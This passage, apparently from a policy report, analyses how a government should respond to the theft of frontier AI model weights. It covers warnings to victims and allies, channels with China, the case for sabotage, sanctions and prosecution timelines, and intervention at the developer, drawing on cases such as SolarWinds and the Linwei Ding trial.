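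The FireEye breach is much stronger evidence for warning other possible victims. FireEye kept investigating how the hackers had got in, and on 13 December 2020 it announced that they had hidden a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations had installed the update. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the same day, and the government later found that the hackers had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Some of these victims had much larger security budgets than FireEye and hadn't noticed. If thieves reach a developer's weights through a supplier, that developer may likewise be the first of several victims to find out, and the others won't know which supplier to check until someone names it.

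### Why a model is harder to counter

FireEye could describe its tools because it had a fixed number of them, and Microsoft could stop EternalBlue by repairing one flaw. A stolen model can write a different program for each attack, so a rule that recognises one program may miss the next. Patching one flaw also doesn't prevent the model from finding another. The developer's list of findings covers only the software the developer has examined, while the thief can use the model to examine any other software, including a target's private code if they have stolen that too.

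A model may also be dangerous outside computing. If the developer's tests show that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the government should warn companies that make DNA to order, so they can check suspicious orders more carefully. This danger can't be patched like a software flaw, so the warning may have to stay in place for years.

Defenders have an advantage that EternalBlue's victims lacked, because the developer still has the model and can let them use it. EternalBlue was built for one bug and couldn't be used to look for others, but a software maker with access to the stolen model can search its own code for the flaws the thief would find. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued after the July intrusion that defenders need "near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes", without a long application process. Hugging Face is a leading host of open-weight models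 and benefits commercially from that view, but it had also just found that commercial models refused to help with its investigation. A developer could prepare for a theft by vetting the makers of the most important software and giving them accounts that it can switch on at once.

Wider access also has risks, because some new users may misuse the model or lose their passwords to someone who will. Those risks matter less once a thief has the weights, though a spy who keeps the stolen model secret is less dangerous to most people than many careless account holders. It therefore makes sense to give access first to organisations that maintain widely used software, then expand it.

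### When protection takes years

Some warnings can't lead to a quick repair. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly disclosed encryption discoveries to the government in private. On 2 December 2026 the NSA called these discoveries a "significant threat" and urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, carrying a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites an official who said the warning wasn't about the theoretical discovery Anthropic had published two days earlier, but a different one. The official wouldn't say which companies had reported it.

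The transition will be slow because encryption is built into so many devices. Operators first have to find every place where they use the vulnerable methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some protections built into hardware may be "difficult or impossible to update" after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment, which can't be done within days of a warning for something like a satellite's electronics.

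If someone then stole a model that could rediscover the unpublished method, telling every owner of vulnerable equipment that night would achieve little. A few could act at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* reports that the NSA also advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. Operators could also stop sending the secrets they need to keep longest over the affected links, or switch to stronger encryption where they have already installed it. No warning would protect messages that an adversary had already recorded in the hope of reading them later. Warnings about encryption therefore need to come years before a theft to be useful, which is a good reason for the NSA to have issued its warning in December.

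### Warning in confidence or in public

Confidential warnings suit other laboratories, their suppliers and the makers of vulnerable software. These are few enough to call, they can act straight away, and most of what they need to know would help an attacker if it became public. A warning to six laboratories may stay secret for a week, but one that mentions the theft to 680 open-source projects, the number to which Anthropic has reported flaws, probably won't stay secret for a day. The warning to maintainers can leave out the theft, because they only need a description of the flaw, a proposed fix and a believable statement that it is urgent.

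Officials have to warn publicly when they can't identify everyone who needs to act. No one has contact details for everyone who runs an old version of Windows, and small organisations seldom belong to the groups that share confidential warnings. A public warning also puts pressure on makers who have ignored a private report of a flaw. But the thief will learn from it that someone has noticed the theft, and other criminals may start searching for the same flaw.

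A public warning can leave out the dangerous details, as the NSA's did, but a vague warning can confuse readers. The NSA warned of a "significant threat" on the same day that the officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, and readers didn't know which kind of encryption was affected. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency investor was soon offering two competing explanations of what the NSA had learned. A government can keep the method secret and still say who should act and what they should do first, which is more useful to most readers than calling the threat significant.

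Officials could first warn the laboratories and suppliers, because both can check for the intruder within the hour. They should then warn the makers of the most exposed software, on the same day if possible. A public warning can usually wait until the first patches are ready, unless attacks have begun or the thief has posted the model online. In those cases secrecy no longer protects much, so the government should publish what it knows, including advice on which services to switch off until a fix arrives.

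## What should allies and the suspected state be told, and how soon?

Allied governments can seize servers, question suspects and watch networks where American officials have no powers. Much of that help is useful only on the first day, so the government should tell the few allies able to give it about the theft within hours. It can usually wait to tell the suspected state, because any message may alert the thief that the theft has been noticed.

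### What allies can do with an early warning

The most urgent call is to the country where the stolen files are. If investigators trace them to a rented server in Rotterdam, Dutch officials can phone the hosting company and send someone to the building while the international police network processes the formal request.

Allies can also search their own ministries, telephone companies and laboratories for the same intruder, if they hear of the theft before their logs are deleted.

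Some of the thief's possible next targets are also in allied countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is in Paris, and American developers run models in data centres in many countries. If the thief got in through one of those data centres, the host government, unlike American officials, can guard the site and may be able to stop a suspected employee from boarding a plane.

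An ally may already be watching the thief's network, but it can look for the stolen weights there only if it knows they are missing. In 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014. When the group attacked the US State Department that November, the Dutch reportedly told the Americans what the attackers were doing, which helped to expel them within about a day.

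### Which channels work within hours

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | Normal work | Likely speed | Best use after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes intelligence agencies | Intercepting foreign communications | Hours | Looking for the weights on foreign networks |
| National cyber centres | Handling intrusions | Hours | Calling hosts and passing on indicators of compromise |
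| UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models | A day or more | Explaining what the stolen model can do |
| International network of AI institutes | Comparing test methods | Weeks | Research on the longer-term risks |

The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intercepted communications for decades. They have secure lines, overnight staff and settled rules for handling secrets. The five countries' national cyber centres also work together routinely, and Britain's is part of GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. But many of the servers a thief might rent are outside the group, in the Netherlands, Germany, France or Singapore, so American officials need a direct number for the cyber centre in each of those countries.

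The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department. If its staff tested the stolen model before release, they may know more about its hacking capabilities than anyone outside the developer, and can help the British cyber centre decide whom to warn. They can't seize a server or order a company to disconnect one. The international network of such institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, to develop common ways of testing models. It is a sensible place to discuss a theft afterwards, but it is too slow and has too broad a membership for reporting one in progress.

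### Reasons for telling allies less

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, American officials gave reporters the bomber's name before the British police had released it, and photographs of evidence from the scene appeared in the *New York Times*. The Manchester police briefly stopped sharing information with the United States. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking within two days, independently of the others. The risk of at least one leak would then be 19 per cent after telling the other four Five Eyes members, and 79 per cent after telling 30 governments.

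A warning can also expose an intelligence source, which may belong to another government. Agencies usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient asks before passing it on. If British intelligence found the weights on a Russian server and told American officials, the Americans would have to ask the British before telling Germany.

Another difficulty, particular to weights, is that an ally that seizes the server gets a working copy of a frontier model, which its own companies may be unable to build. Allies do spy on each other. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that Britain's GCHQ had broken into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telephone company. The developer can at least let the ally check the files without opening them. It sends a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents, and the ally calculates a hash of the seized copy. If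 the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they don't, the thief may have encrypted or altered the files, and examiners will need to look more closely.

The two governments should also agree on who keeps the disk and when they will destroy it. The ally could secretly break that agreement, but a copy held by an ally is usually less dangerous than one held by the thief. Fear of what the Dutch police might do with the only reachable copy is a poor reason to leave it on a running server.

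Officials can reduce all these risks by telling each ally only what it needs to act. The country with the server needs the address, the approximate file size and a request to disconnect the machine without switching it off. Other cyber centres need the indicators of compromise. Neither needs to know at first which model was stolen or how the theft was discovered.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

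If the suspect is China, officials will probably think of the incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in nearly the same words, but referred to AI incidents. The governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November.

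Neither the United States nor China explained what would count as an incident, how their hotline would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the hotline amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Model theft isn't on that list. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the hotline and what would happen after an alert.

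UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives 27 November as the date the two sides confirmed for the next round of talks. As of 2 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, or that anyone had used or tested the channel. An American official who needed it in the first hours after a theft might therefore find nobody on duty at the other end. The dialogue is also [part of the two countries' trade consultations](), so economic officials lead it rather than people who handle intrusions.

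 The Chinese commerce ministry described that arrangement in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

Even a working channel might not cover a theft. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general requirement that companies report stolen weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A theft that has not yet caused harm would probably fall below that threshold.

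The two militaries have other contacts. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But the other side may not take a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An ambassador can deliver a message within hours and may be more reliable.

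### Asking, warning and accusing

What officials have to establish before sending a message depends on its content.

| Message | Example | What the sender needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Please preserve the server at this address | Where the files went |
| Warning of danger | Criminals may have a model that can attack hospitals | What the model can do |
| Warning of consequences | We will respond if anyone uses it against our power grid | What the government is prepared to do |
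| Accusation | Your intelligence service took the weights | Who ordered the theft |

Asking the suspected state for help makes most sense when the thieves look like criminals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang point out that even rival states want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They compare this shared interest to the one in controlling nuclear and chemical materials. Beijing might therefore help find a criminal group that had put the weights on a Chinese server.

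If a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights, it could learn from a request to the Chinese government which server the Americans have found. Officials should normally wait to send the request until investigators have secured the copies and records in friendly countries. They might send it sooner if the files are already on a Chinese server, nothing is left to secure in friendly countries, and the evidence points to criminals.

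A government can warn of consequences before it knows who stole the weights, because the warning can apply to whoever uses the model. The warning becomes urgent if an attack seems close. In October 2016, the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the presidential election, using a channel the two countries had set up for computer incidents, but WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the vote. A warning may discourage the thief's next step, but it can't force the thief to return the weights.

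An accusation can wait for better evidence, and is unlikely to produce a confession. On 1 December 2026 China's commerce ministry said American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). A denial doesn't show that the accusation was wrong, but it does mean Washington should know what it wants to achieve by accusing another state.

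### The case for sabotage

Some officials may want to hit back instead of sending a message. The best-known argument they could draw on also comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state if it controls the AI and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way.

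States also have the means to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance, from covert operations that spoil training to physical attacks on data centres. Every government knows this, so none dares to bid openly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

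Stealing weights initially brings a rival closer to the victim's level but doesn't give it sole control of superintelligence. An official could still extend the argument to a theft, reasoning that the rival can use the stolen model to help build a better one, so the United States should disable its project before it gets ahead. But for stolen weights, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better security, to keep rogue actors from getting them. They also want states to communicate in advance which actions would bring which response. A surprise attack right after a theft can't deter that theft, and if nobody had threatened it, the other side may not understand what it is for.

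The most practical objection to sabotage is that the stolen weights can be copied. The chips needed to run a two-terabyte model fit in four ordinary eight-chip servers. A rival state can put those almost anywhere and keep another copy of the weights on a disk in a safe. Sabotage can do more against the training of a successor, because that requires a large site with a great deal of power, which is hard to hide or replace. It might therefore delay the rival's next model by months but leave the stolen one usable.

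Uncertain attribution makes the threat less credible and carrying it out more dangerous. A thief can work through rented servers in several countries, so the government may blame the wrong state, and an attack on that state's data centre would be unprovoked. Even the right state could see a destructive reply as the start of a larger conflict, because governments have usually treated the theft of secrets as spying. Technicians who find an intruder in a data centre's power supply can't easily tell whether the target is one AI project or the whole electricity grid, and they may assume that other attacks are coming.

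The retaliation could hit American data centres, which would be vulnerable to the same kinds of sabotage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and a frightened person can also escalate a conflict.

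The risk that doing nothing will invite another theft is a fair reason to prepare sabotage, but not to carry it out within hours. If the aim is to punish the thief or delay its next model, the data centre will still be there next month, when investigators will know more about who was responsible.

Speed could matter if the only stolen copy is on a machine in the suspected state and an American agency already has access to that machine. The agency might then be able to delete the files before the thief copies them, though it may have only a couple of hours. An agency without access would probably need weeks or months to get it. An agency with access should still check first whether the files have gone elsewhere, because deleting one of two copies would reveal that the agency was inside the network and leave the thief with the model.

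## Do sanctions and prosecution lose anything by waiting?

A government that decides against sabotage can still punish a theft of weights with economic sanctions or criminal charges. Both depend on attribution, which means identifying who carried out or ordered the intrusion and usually takes weeks or months. In the three well-known hacks compared below, American officials imposed sanctions between 39 and 482 days after the hack was discovered, and there is no sign that the slower sanctions achieved less. A few steps in a criminal case must happen within days, such as searching the home of a suspect who has booked a flight.

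### How investigators work out who did it

Investigators usually start by comparing the intruder's servers, programs and working hours with those of known groups. These traces prove little by themselves, because an intruder can rent a server in another country, copy another group's code and work at night. Secret intelligence is often stronger evidence. An agency that has access to the hackers' own network, as Dutch intelligence reportedly had with Cozy Bear, may be able to watch the theft happen, but it can rarely publish its evidence without losing that access.

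The evidence that governments can publish often comes from the intruders' mistakes. After hackers attacked the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, FBI director James Comey said they had usually hidden behind other people's servers but sometimes forgot and connected from addresses that only North Koreans used. The FBI later linked accounts behind the attack to ones that Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, used under his real name. That work took years and, according to the FBI's affidavit, about 100 search warrants and 85 formal requests to other countries.

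Early findings are often wrong because they rest on the easiest traces to find. In February 1998, in a case investigators called Solar Sunrise, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre reportedly told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyberwar. About three weeks later, the FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, who had help from an 18-year-old in Israel.

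Intruders sometimes plant false clues, although nobody had tried to frame Iraq. In February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean and Chinese groups. The security company Kaspersky found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the program matched North Korean malware exactly but didn't fit the rest of the code, so somebody had forged it. In October 2020, 983 days after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers. A state that steals weights would have a similar reason to plant clues pointing at a rival.

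### How long the government has taken

The table gives the number of days from discovery in brackets.

| Hack | Discovery | Public attribution by the US | Sanctions | Public charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (25) | 2 January 2015 (39) | 6 September 2018 (1,382) |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 (221) | 6 September 2018 (482) | 6 September 2018 (482) |
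| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 5 January 2021, tentative (23); 15 April 2021, formal (123) | 15 April 2021 (123) | None known |

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, and the White House blamed it for WannaCry. For SolarWinds, four agencies first said only that the hackers were probably Russian. Three months later, the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Prosecutors charged Park over both Sony and WannaCry in a single complaint, which they filed under seal in June 2018 and published that September.

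SolarWinds is the closest of the three to a covert theft of weights, because the hackers were spies who tried to stay hidden. But they left traces at many organisations, while a thief who takes weights may leave traces only at the developer and a few hosting companies. Attribution could therefore take longer, although fairly few states can run a frontier model.

It is hard to show that these delays did any harm. The fastest response was to the Sony hack, where sanctions followed within six weeks. Yet according to the complaint against Park, the same hackers went on to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and release WannaCry in 2017. The charges came much later, but North Korea wouldn't have handed Park over in 2014 either. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and nobody knows what the hackers would have done after a faster or slower response.

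### An accusation nearly two years in the making

The American accusation against six Chinese AI companies in September 2026 was also slow. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, or training on American models' answers, since "at least late 2024". The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government ordered it.

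Even after all that time, the agencies' account contains conflicting dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, while the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Still, a company that wanted to dispute the accusation could begin with these dates.

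The agencies published the accusation together with practical advice that could have come out much earlier, because it works whoever is responsible. They told developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to make answers to suspected distillers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can switch suspects to weaker models without telling them. Unless the agencies had already given the advice privately, the delay let the accused companies collect more answers. After a theft of weights, a government can likewise share the intruder's technical traces before it knows who is responsible.

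### What the law requires

American law offers several ways to punish the theft of weights, and none requires the government to act within days. The weights should count as trade secrets if the developer took reasonable steps to protect them.

| Legal basis | What the government can do | What it has to establish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Freeze assets and ban dealings | A foreigner took part in serious hacking, such as a major theft of trade secrets | None |
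| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (2023) | Freeze assets, restrict loans and exports | A foreigner knowingly took part in or benefited from a major trade-secret theft that threatens American security or the economy | None |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Imprison for up to 15 years per count | The thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government | Five years |
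| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | Imprison for up to 10 years per count | The thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner | Five years |

Sanctions need less proof than convictions. The Treasury needs only reason to believe that someone meets the criteria for sanctions. It can rely on classified evidence, and courts seldom overrule it. Prosecutors have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

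The 2023 act requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on the foreigners it covers, which is the closest thing to a deadline in either sanctions law. The government took more than three years to use the act. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first case, in February 2026, against the Russian company Operation Zero and its owner. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, Operation Zero had dealt in hacking tools stolen from an American company, and the Treasury used the 2015 order against the same network. As with weights, nobody could take back the copies already sold, but the sanctions made it riskier to do business with the seller.

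The five-year limit on prosecutions usually gives prosecutors enough time. They can meet it by filing charges under seal, and a court can suspend it for up to three years while they wait for evidence from abroad. But the SolarWinds hackers did most of their work in 2019 and 2020, so unless prosecutors have filed charges under seal, it may already be too late to bring some of them.

### Linwei Ding's last month at Google

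Linwei Ding was a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI data centres. According to the original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He copied their contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, had offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He didn't tell Google about either. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he were at work.

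Google caught him more or less by accident. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, and this time the company noticed. He told an investigator he only wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its records and found the older uploads. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the flight. A week later, the FBI searched his accounts under a second warrant and found the 500 files.

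Google and the FBI went from discovering the main theft to a search in eight days, over the New Year holiday. But Google had already lost three weeks by accepting Ding's word. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so after he had signed the statement. If a developer finds an employee with a few stolen files, it should search that person's whole history the same day.

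The rest of the case took years. A grand jury charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft on 5 March 2024, and officers arrested him in California the next day. In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

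On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding "knew or intended" between May 2022 and April 2023 to benefit the Chinese government. Ding may have formed that intention later in 2023, but by then he had already taken the files. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, see the ruling as a warning that timing can undermine economic espionage charges. The case is also a reason not to wait, because two years of investigation didn't supply the missing link to a state. The trade-secret convictions didn't require that link and survived, so prosecutors who catch an insider with weights could start with that charge and add espionage only if they find the evidence.

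On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the restitution at more than $189,000 and the fine at $25,000, while Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* puts the fine at $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing his conviction.

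Sanctions came last, on 19 October 2026, 1,025 days after Google discovered the main theft. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms under the 2023 act. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China threatened unspecified "necessary measures" in response. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* adds that MiraclePlus denies it ever invested in Zhisuan. In the indictment, prosecutors describe an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. If officials had sanctioned investors in the first week, they would have had much less evidence to counter that denial.

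Ding took documents about chips and software, not weights, and he took them slowly. An insider could carry weights out on a disk in one evening and fly abroad the next morning. The FBI might then have hours to act instead of the eight days it had with Ding.

### Which steps can't wait

Prosecutors can seek a suspect's arrest before he boards a plane by filing a short complaint, without waiting for an indictment. A judge who finds probable cause can issue an arrest warrant the same day. But an early arrest starts two deadlines. Prosecutors normally have 30 days to obtain an indictment, and the trial should start within another 70, although courts allow many exceptions. If the evidence is thin, a search may be the better first step. Ding was still in California when he was arrested, two months after the FBI searched his home. At the airport, border officers can inspect a departing traveller's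 luggage without a warrant, though courts disagree about how thoroughly they may search a laptop or phone. Officers might find a disk with the weights on it, but not a copy the traveller has already uploaded.

Seizing devices is urgent because a suspect can wipe them in minutes, sometimes remotely. Agents have the best chance of recovering evidence if they arrive unannounced while a computer is unlocked, since encryption can make a locked one useless to them. This is a good reason for a developer to call the FBI before confronting an employee. Ding could have deleted the files from his account in the 29 days between signing his statement and the search, but luckily they were still there.

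Money can disappear just as fast. President Obama's 2015 order gives its targets no advance notice, on the grounds that they could transfer their assets instantly. The emergency-powers law behind the order also lets the government freeze assets while it is still investigating. An early freeze would be most useful against criminals who sell weights or collect a ransom. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and published addresses that held the money so that other exchanges could block them, but the hackers had already converted some of it and spread it across thousands of addresses.

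The FBI sometimes recovers money later. In June 2021, a month after Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, the FBI seized 63.7 of them. It could trace them on bitcoin's public ledger and had obtained the key to the address that held them. Exchanges need only a list of addresses to block stolen money, so officials can send them one before identifying the thief.

### Does quick punishment deter better?

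The evidence that swift punishment deters people better is weak, although most theories of deterrence assume it. Some officials will argue for quick sanctions out of a reasonable worry that a thief who sees no response for months, or another state that is watching, may conclude that stealing weights has no consequences. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment, and researchers have studied speed less. Spies who work for a foreign government also face little risk of arrest, however quickly prosecutors act, as long as they stay in their own country.

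Fast and slow punishments of state hackers have had similarly disappointing results. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned a Shanghai hacker over a break-in at the Treasury, about 40 days after the Treasury learned of it. Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China* reports that the same action covered a company tied to the Salt Typhoon telephone hacks. That August, American and allied agencies were still warning about Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Chinese state security set up a front company for hacking in 2010, and the Treasury did not sanction it until 2024, according to The Frontier Post's *Treasury Sanctions China-Linked Hackers for Targeting U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The sanctions over SolarWinds did not stop the SVR, and in January 2024 Microsoft discovered the same hackers in its senior managers' email.

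All of them might have hacked even more without the sanctions, and nobody can measure that. Sanctions and charges can also make it harder for hackers to travel or for their companies to find foreign customers. These effects last for years, so starting a few months late loses only a small part of them.

The best evidence that punishment can change a state's behaviour comes from China in 2014 and 2015. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, some of it dating back to 2006. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. That September, before the United States had imposed any, President Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye later found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014,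 though it attributed part of the fall to Xi's reorganisation of the military. The improvement was temporary, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Still, the charges in that case came years late, and if the sanctions worked, they worked as a threat. A government that has prepared sanctions but not imposed them can offer to hold them back in exchange for a concession. After a theft of weights, it might ask the other state not to sell the model or give it to hackers. The government could at least tell if the model turned up for sale.

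Insiders are easier to deter than foreign spies because most of them live where the police can reach them. Chhabria rejected Ding's request for home confinement partly because he thought it wouldn't discourage others. A future insider might notice the short sentence, but might also notice that Ding uploaded files for almost a year and that Google found out 19 months after he started. Detecting thefts like his sooner would probably deter future insiders more than filing charges a few weeks earlier.

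## Should the government take control of the developer at once?

In most thefts, taking over the developer at once would be a mistake. Officials need the developer's logs, its network engineers and its knowledge of the model, and they can usually get all three within hours without running the company. A takeover wouldn't affect the stolen copy, and it would probably lack a legal basis.

### Five degrees of intervention

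| Intervention | What it could change in the first hours | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Officials on site by consent | They see new evidence as the staff find it | The developer's agreement |
| Preservation order | Automatic deletion stops, and destroying evidence becomes riskier | A subpoena or court order |
| Order to suspend a model or network | A transfer still under way stops, if the order covers the right machines | A law that fits, which may be hard to find |
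| Compelled priorities | Cloud and security companies serve the response before other customers | An order under the Defense Production Act |
| Seizure | Officials replace the managers and decide who has access | Probably a new act of Congress |

If the developer invites in a few specialists from the FBI and CISA, they can read the logs alongside the company's staff and call a hosting company or an intelligence agency from the same room. The engineers don't have to write reports while they are trying to close connections. The developer can ask the officials to leave, and its lawyers may worry that the officials will find unrelated wrongdoing. Before any theft, the two sides could agree on what officials may look at and how they may use it.

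A preservation order helps when officials doubt that the developer will keep its records. The preservation requests that investigators send to hosting companies may not cover a developer's internal logs and messages, but a prosecutor can demand those with a grand jury subpoena or have agents collect them under a warrant. Even a letter announcing an investigation helps, because managers who then destroy records can hardly claim that they didn't know about the investigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

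A suspension order can stop a copy in progress and protect the developer's other models if it makes the developer disconnect the machines that hold the weights. Switching off the public service does neither, unless the intruder is getting in through it. No American law seems to give officials a general power to disconnect a private company's network immediately, so they would mostly have to persuade the developer, which has its own reasons to stop the theft.

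The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it. After a theft, the government could use it to get computing power for analysing logs, or to bring in a security firm that is busy with other clients. It could perhaps also make the developer run the stolen model for software makers looking for flaws. Under Commerce Department rules, the government can require a company to answer an emergency order in as little as six hours. The Act protects a company that obeys from being sued by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

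In January 2001, President Clinton used the Act, together with a law on natural gas, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. The suppliers could do this quickly because they already had the gas and the pipelines. Building something new takes longer. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, and the first ones arrived about three weeks later, even though the company had already started work. The Act is therefore most useful for services that a company already provides. Congress has to renew most of it periodically, so lawyers would need to check that it was in force.

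Seizure means officials run the company, control its buildings and hold its remaining weights. A search warrant is much more limited, because agents take the evidence and leave the managers in charge.

### The case for moving fast

An insider who has copied one model may still be at work the next morning, with access to others. The insider could next steal an unreleased model more dangerous than the first. The insider might even belong to the security team investigating the theft, in which case the developer's reports to the government would be unreliable.

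Managers can also have reasons to hide a theft. In November 2016, hackers told Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, that they had taken data on millions of the company's users and drivers. He arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber over an earlier breach. New managers disclosed the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation. A frontier developer that is raising money or preparing to sell shares would have even more to lose from disclosing a theft.

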